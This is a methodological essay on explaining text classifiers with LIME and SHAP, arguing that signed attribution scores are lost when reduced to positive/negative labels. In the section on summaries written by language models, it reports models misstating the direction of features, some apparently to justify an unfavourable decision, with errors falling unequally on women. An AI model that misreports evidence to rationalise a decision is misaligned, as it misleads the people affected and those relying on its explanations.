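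*Leveraging Explainable AI for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes a classifier that decides whether a person or one of five AI systems wrote a text. Using LIME, the paper lists ten important words for each of the six classes. Words such as "ensure" and "usage" appear on several lists, which the paper interprets as evidence of their broad relevance. But a word can be important for two classes because it raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, and a list without signs and classes doesn't distinguish these effects.

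Pooling the labels over classes makes the summary even less informative, because a word's share of positive labels can then reflect the number of classes rather than anything about the word. Suppose a word raises the logit of one class out of six and leaves the others unchanged. On the probability scale, it gets one positive score and five negative ones, so it is "17% positive". With three classes, the same kind of word would be 33% positive.

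### A positive score is not positive sentiment

The confusion between a word's score and its sentiment, described earlier, also matters when studies test explanations by comparing word scores with word sentiment. SST-2, the film-review dataset, allows this comparison because its words are tagged from very negative to very positive.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used these tags to test Marg, the method described earlier that averages over BERT's replacements. For a sentence correctly classified as positive, they expected positive words to have clearly positive scores, neutral words to have scores near zero and negative words to have negative scores. These expectations depend on the target class:

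| Sentiment of the word | Expected score, target "positive" | Expected score, target "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| positive ("brilliant") | positive | negative |
| neutral ("film") | near zero | near zero |
| negative ("dull") | negative | positive |

In one of their examples, a sentence classified as negative, "bit" softened "disappointing" and got a negative score for the class "negative". The word isn't unpleasant, and it made the sentence sound less negative. Labeling it "negative" without naming the class would suggest that it made the sentence sound more negative.

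On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in a sentence included 72% of its positive words, versus 64% for a baseline that replaced words with padding. SST sentences average about 20 tokens, so ten random tokens would include about half of the positive words. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for the baseline.

*Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) also measures how well scores correlate with word-level sentiment for a DistilBERT classifier.

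These results measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, a difference that Ju and colleagues demonstrated on RACE. For the classifier that relied on "any" and "than", scores that correctly exposed the error would match the tags poorly, because both words are neutral.

### What labels do to later analysis

An analyst can derive any of these labels from the signed scores but can't recover the scores from the labels. A word that is positive in 90 texts and negative in 10 could have a mean score of −0.041, as above, or of +0.449 if it scored +0.50 in each of the 90 texts and −0.01 in each of the 10. Labels for word fragments have the same problem. Fragments with scores of +0.30 and −0.10 add up to +0.20, while +0.10 and −0.30 add up to −0.20, but both pairs become "one positive, one negative".

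Comparisons between groups can come out backwards. Suppose a classifier screens job applications, and someone examines the word "part-time" in applications from two groups:

| | Scores of "part-time" | Share positive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| group A | +0.01 in 90%, −0.50 in 10% | 90% | −0.041 |
| group B | +0.30 in 40%, −0.01 in 60% | 40% | +0.114 |

The shares suggest that the word helps group A more, but on average it lowers group A's chances and raises group B's.

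Labels can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose a word's limit score is +0.006 in every application, but the standard error is 0.006 in one group and 0.012 in the other. The word's estimated score will be positive about 84% of the time in the first group and 69% in the second, even though the expected mean score is the same in both. This could easily happen if the surrogate fits one group's texts less well.

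Text length has a similar effect. Suppose three words in every text clearly raise the target probability, and the rest have no effect, so their scores split evenly between positive and negative. About 65% of the words in a ten-word text will then have positive scores, compared with about 52% in a 100-word text. A group that writes longer texts will therefore seem to have less evidence in its favour.

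Correlations usually shrink. If the scores follow a normal distribution centred on zero and have a correlation of $r$ with some other quantity, replacing them with their signs reduces the correlation to

$$r\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,r$$

When scores centred on zero are reduced to positive and negative labels, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40, and detecting a weak correlation takes about 57% more texts. If 90% of the scores are positive, the correlation of 0.50 falls to about 0.29. When the scores are very uneven in size, as with "part-time", the correlation can even change sign.

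No published experiment seems to have compared analysts who see signed scores with analysts who see polarity labels for the same explanations. The case against reducing scores early therefore rests on arithmetic like this, and it is unknown how often the errors change a real conclusion.

### Summaries written by language models

In the most closely related experiments, language models describe explanations in ordinary prose. The explanations are SHAP values for tabular data rather than LIME scores for text, and the models receive signed numbers rather than labels. The experiments are still useful because they show how often the prose preserves a value's sign.

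Van den Bulck and colleagues used four datasets on credit, employment and education, with 100 people from each who had received an unfavourable prediction. Five language models wrote an explanation for each person from the three largest SHAP values and the person's data. Another model then extracted the direction that each explanation gave for each feature, and the researchers compared it with the real sign:

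| Model | Signs described correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For the students whose top three features all favoured passing, two of the Mistral models described favourable features as risks, apparently to justify the decision.

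Errors of this kind can affect groups unequally. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, and its explanations linked longer experience with stability. More women than men had one to five years (53% against 26%), so the model got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The cause was the experience value rather than the group label. Young employees were affected in the same way, and relabelling them as older barely changed the accuracy.

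Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, tested how four language models handle signs that contradict common sense. They reversed the signs and the order of importance of SHAP values before giving them to the models, so that scoring goals might appear to hurt a football team's chance of an award. The models restored the original sign for 15% to 31% of the features, compared with an ordinary error rate of about 4% or less.

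A correct LIME score can look odd, such as a negative score for "good" in a review that says "not good". A language model might well report it as positive. It is unclear whether polarity labels would make this error more likely, since "lowers the probability" may be easier to copy than −0.04. But labels don't show which words matter most, so a model that receives only labels may base its explanation on noise.

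Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues gave the models values for class 1 only and told them to describe every effect relative to that class, so that it would be clear which class was meant. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a system of several language-model agents revised its explanations over repeated rounds, which made the explanations more faithful to the original values. Checking a summary this way requires the original signed scores.

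### Better ways to simplify

**A neutral band.** Adding a third label, "neutral", stops noise from counting as evidence. For a word with a mean score $\bar b$ over repeated runs and a standard error $\text{SE}$ for that mean, a simple rule is

$$\text{label} = \begin{cases} \text{positive} & \text{if } \bar b > t \\ \text{negative} & \text{if } \bar b < -t \\ \text{neutral} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad t = \max(c \cdot \text{SE},\, m)$$

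The multiplier $c$ controls how often words are labelled because of noise. With ten runs of the 100-word review, seven or eight of the 98 irrelevant words would still pass the first part of the threshold at $c = 2$, and one or two would pass at $c = 3$.

Choosing the minimum size $m$ means judging which effects are too small to matter. Without it, any word whose limit score isn't exactly zero would get a label after enough runs, including the irrelevant words in the toy review that LIME scores at −0.002.

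The neutral band works well for the word that was "90% positive". With one run per text, a standard error of 0.006 and a threshold of 0.02, about 86 texts become neutral, 4 positive and 10 negative. The band doesn't help with the two four-word texts. All eight scores exceed 0.02 in absolute value, so the counts stay the same. A neutral score also doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the word, since strong effects in opposite directions can cancel.

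Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, apply a stricter version of this idea to images. They fit the surrogate to 10,000 bootstrap samples and calculate the sign entropy of each image region, where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the estimated probabilities of a positive and a negative score:

$$H = -p^+\log_2 p^+ - p^-\log_2 p^-$$

The entropy is 0 if a region's sign never changes, 0.47 if the sign is positive 90% of the time, and 1 if both signs are equally likely. SLICE removes regions with an entropy above 0 and repeats the process. Only one of 200 combinations of image and model had no stable regions. A later method by the same group, *BELIEF* (2025), penalizes unstable signs during the fit and runs much faster.

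However, stable signs are not necessarily faithful. Bandyopadhyay, Bindra and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of 'SLICE'* that SLICE was more consistent than LIME, but they found that LIME's explanations often overlapped better with the object in the picture. For text, labelling a word neutral is less disruptive than removing it, because removal changes the scores of the remaining words.

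**Separate totals.** Reporting the positive and negative totals side by side distinguishes the two four-word texts, which get +0.40 and −0.15 in the first case and +0.05 and −0.45 in the second. But totals collect noise from every word. An irrelevant word adds $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$, to each side on average. In the "not good" review, with a standard error of 0.006, the 98 irrelevant words add about 0.23 to each total:

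| | Positive total | Negative total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit scores | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| typical single run | +0.23 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| mean of ten runs | +0.07 | −0.66 | −0.58 |

The single run appears to show substantial evidence for the target class where there is none. Averaging the runs before separating positive from negative scores removes most of this error, and leaving out neutral words removes most of the rest.

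The safest approach is to average, compare and correlate the signed scores, then add positive and negative labels to the results. This prevents the errors in the "part-time" example and takes no extra work, because the scores already exist.

A chart can show both the size and the sign of a score. In *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) use bars to show the words that influenced a classifier for suspected HIV. The length of each bar shows the word's average importance, and the colour shows the class. They took the importance from attention weights, which have no sign, and found the direction by masking each word and checking how the output changed. A word with a lot of attention but almost no effect on the output could therefore get a long bar whose colour depends on a tiny change in the output. With LIME, the length and the colour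 can come from the same score.

### What to store

Storing the following for each explanation makes it possible to choose or change a summary later:

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| text and classifier | the exact text and the model version |
| signed scores | every distinct word and every run, with word positions if LIME scored occurrences separately |
| target class | its name and index, and the classifier's probability for the full text |
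| settings | package version, number of perturbed texts, kernel width, explanation length, word selection, and how LIME splits and removes words |
| random seed | one for each run |
| surrogate fit | intercept, R² and the surrogate's estimate for the full text |

By default, the LIME package doesn't save all of this. It returns ten words unless the user asks for more, and it doesn't use a fixed seed unless the user sets one. Its function for saving an explanation to a file writes a web page, so a script has to save the numbers separately.

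Storage space is rarely a reason to keep only labels. The scores for a 100-word text take up about 400 bytes per run. Also keeping the 5,000 rows of ones and zeros and the classifier's output for one class on each row takes about 80 kilobytes. With this data, an analyst can refit the surrogate with a different kernel width or estimate standard errors without running the classifier again.
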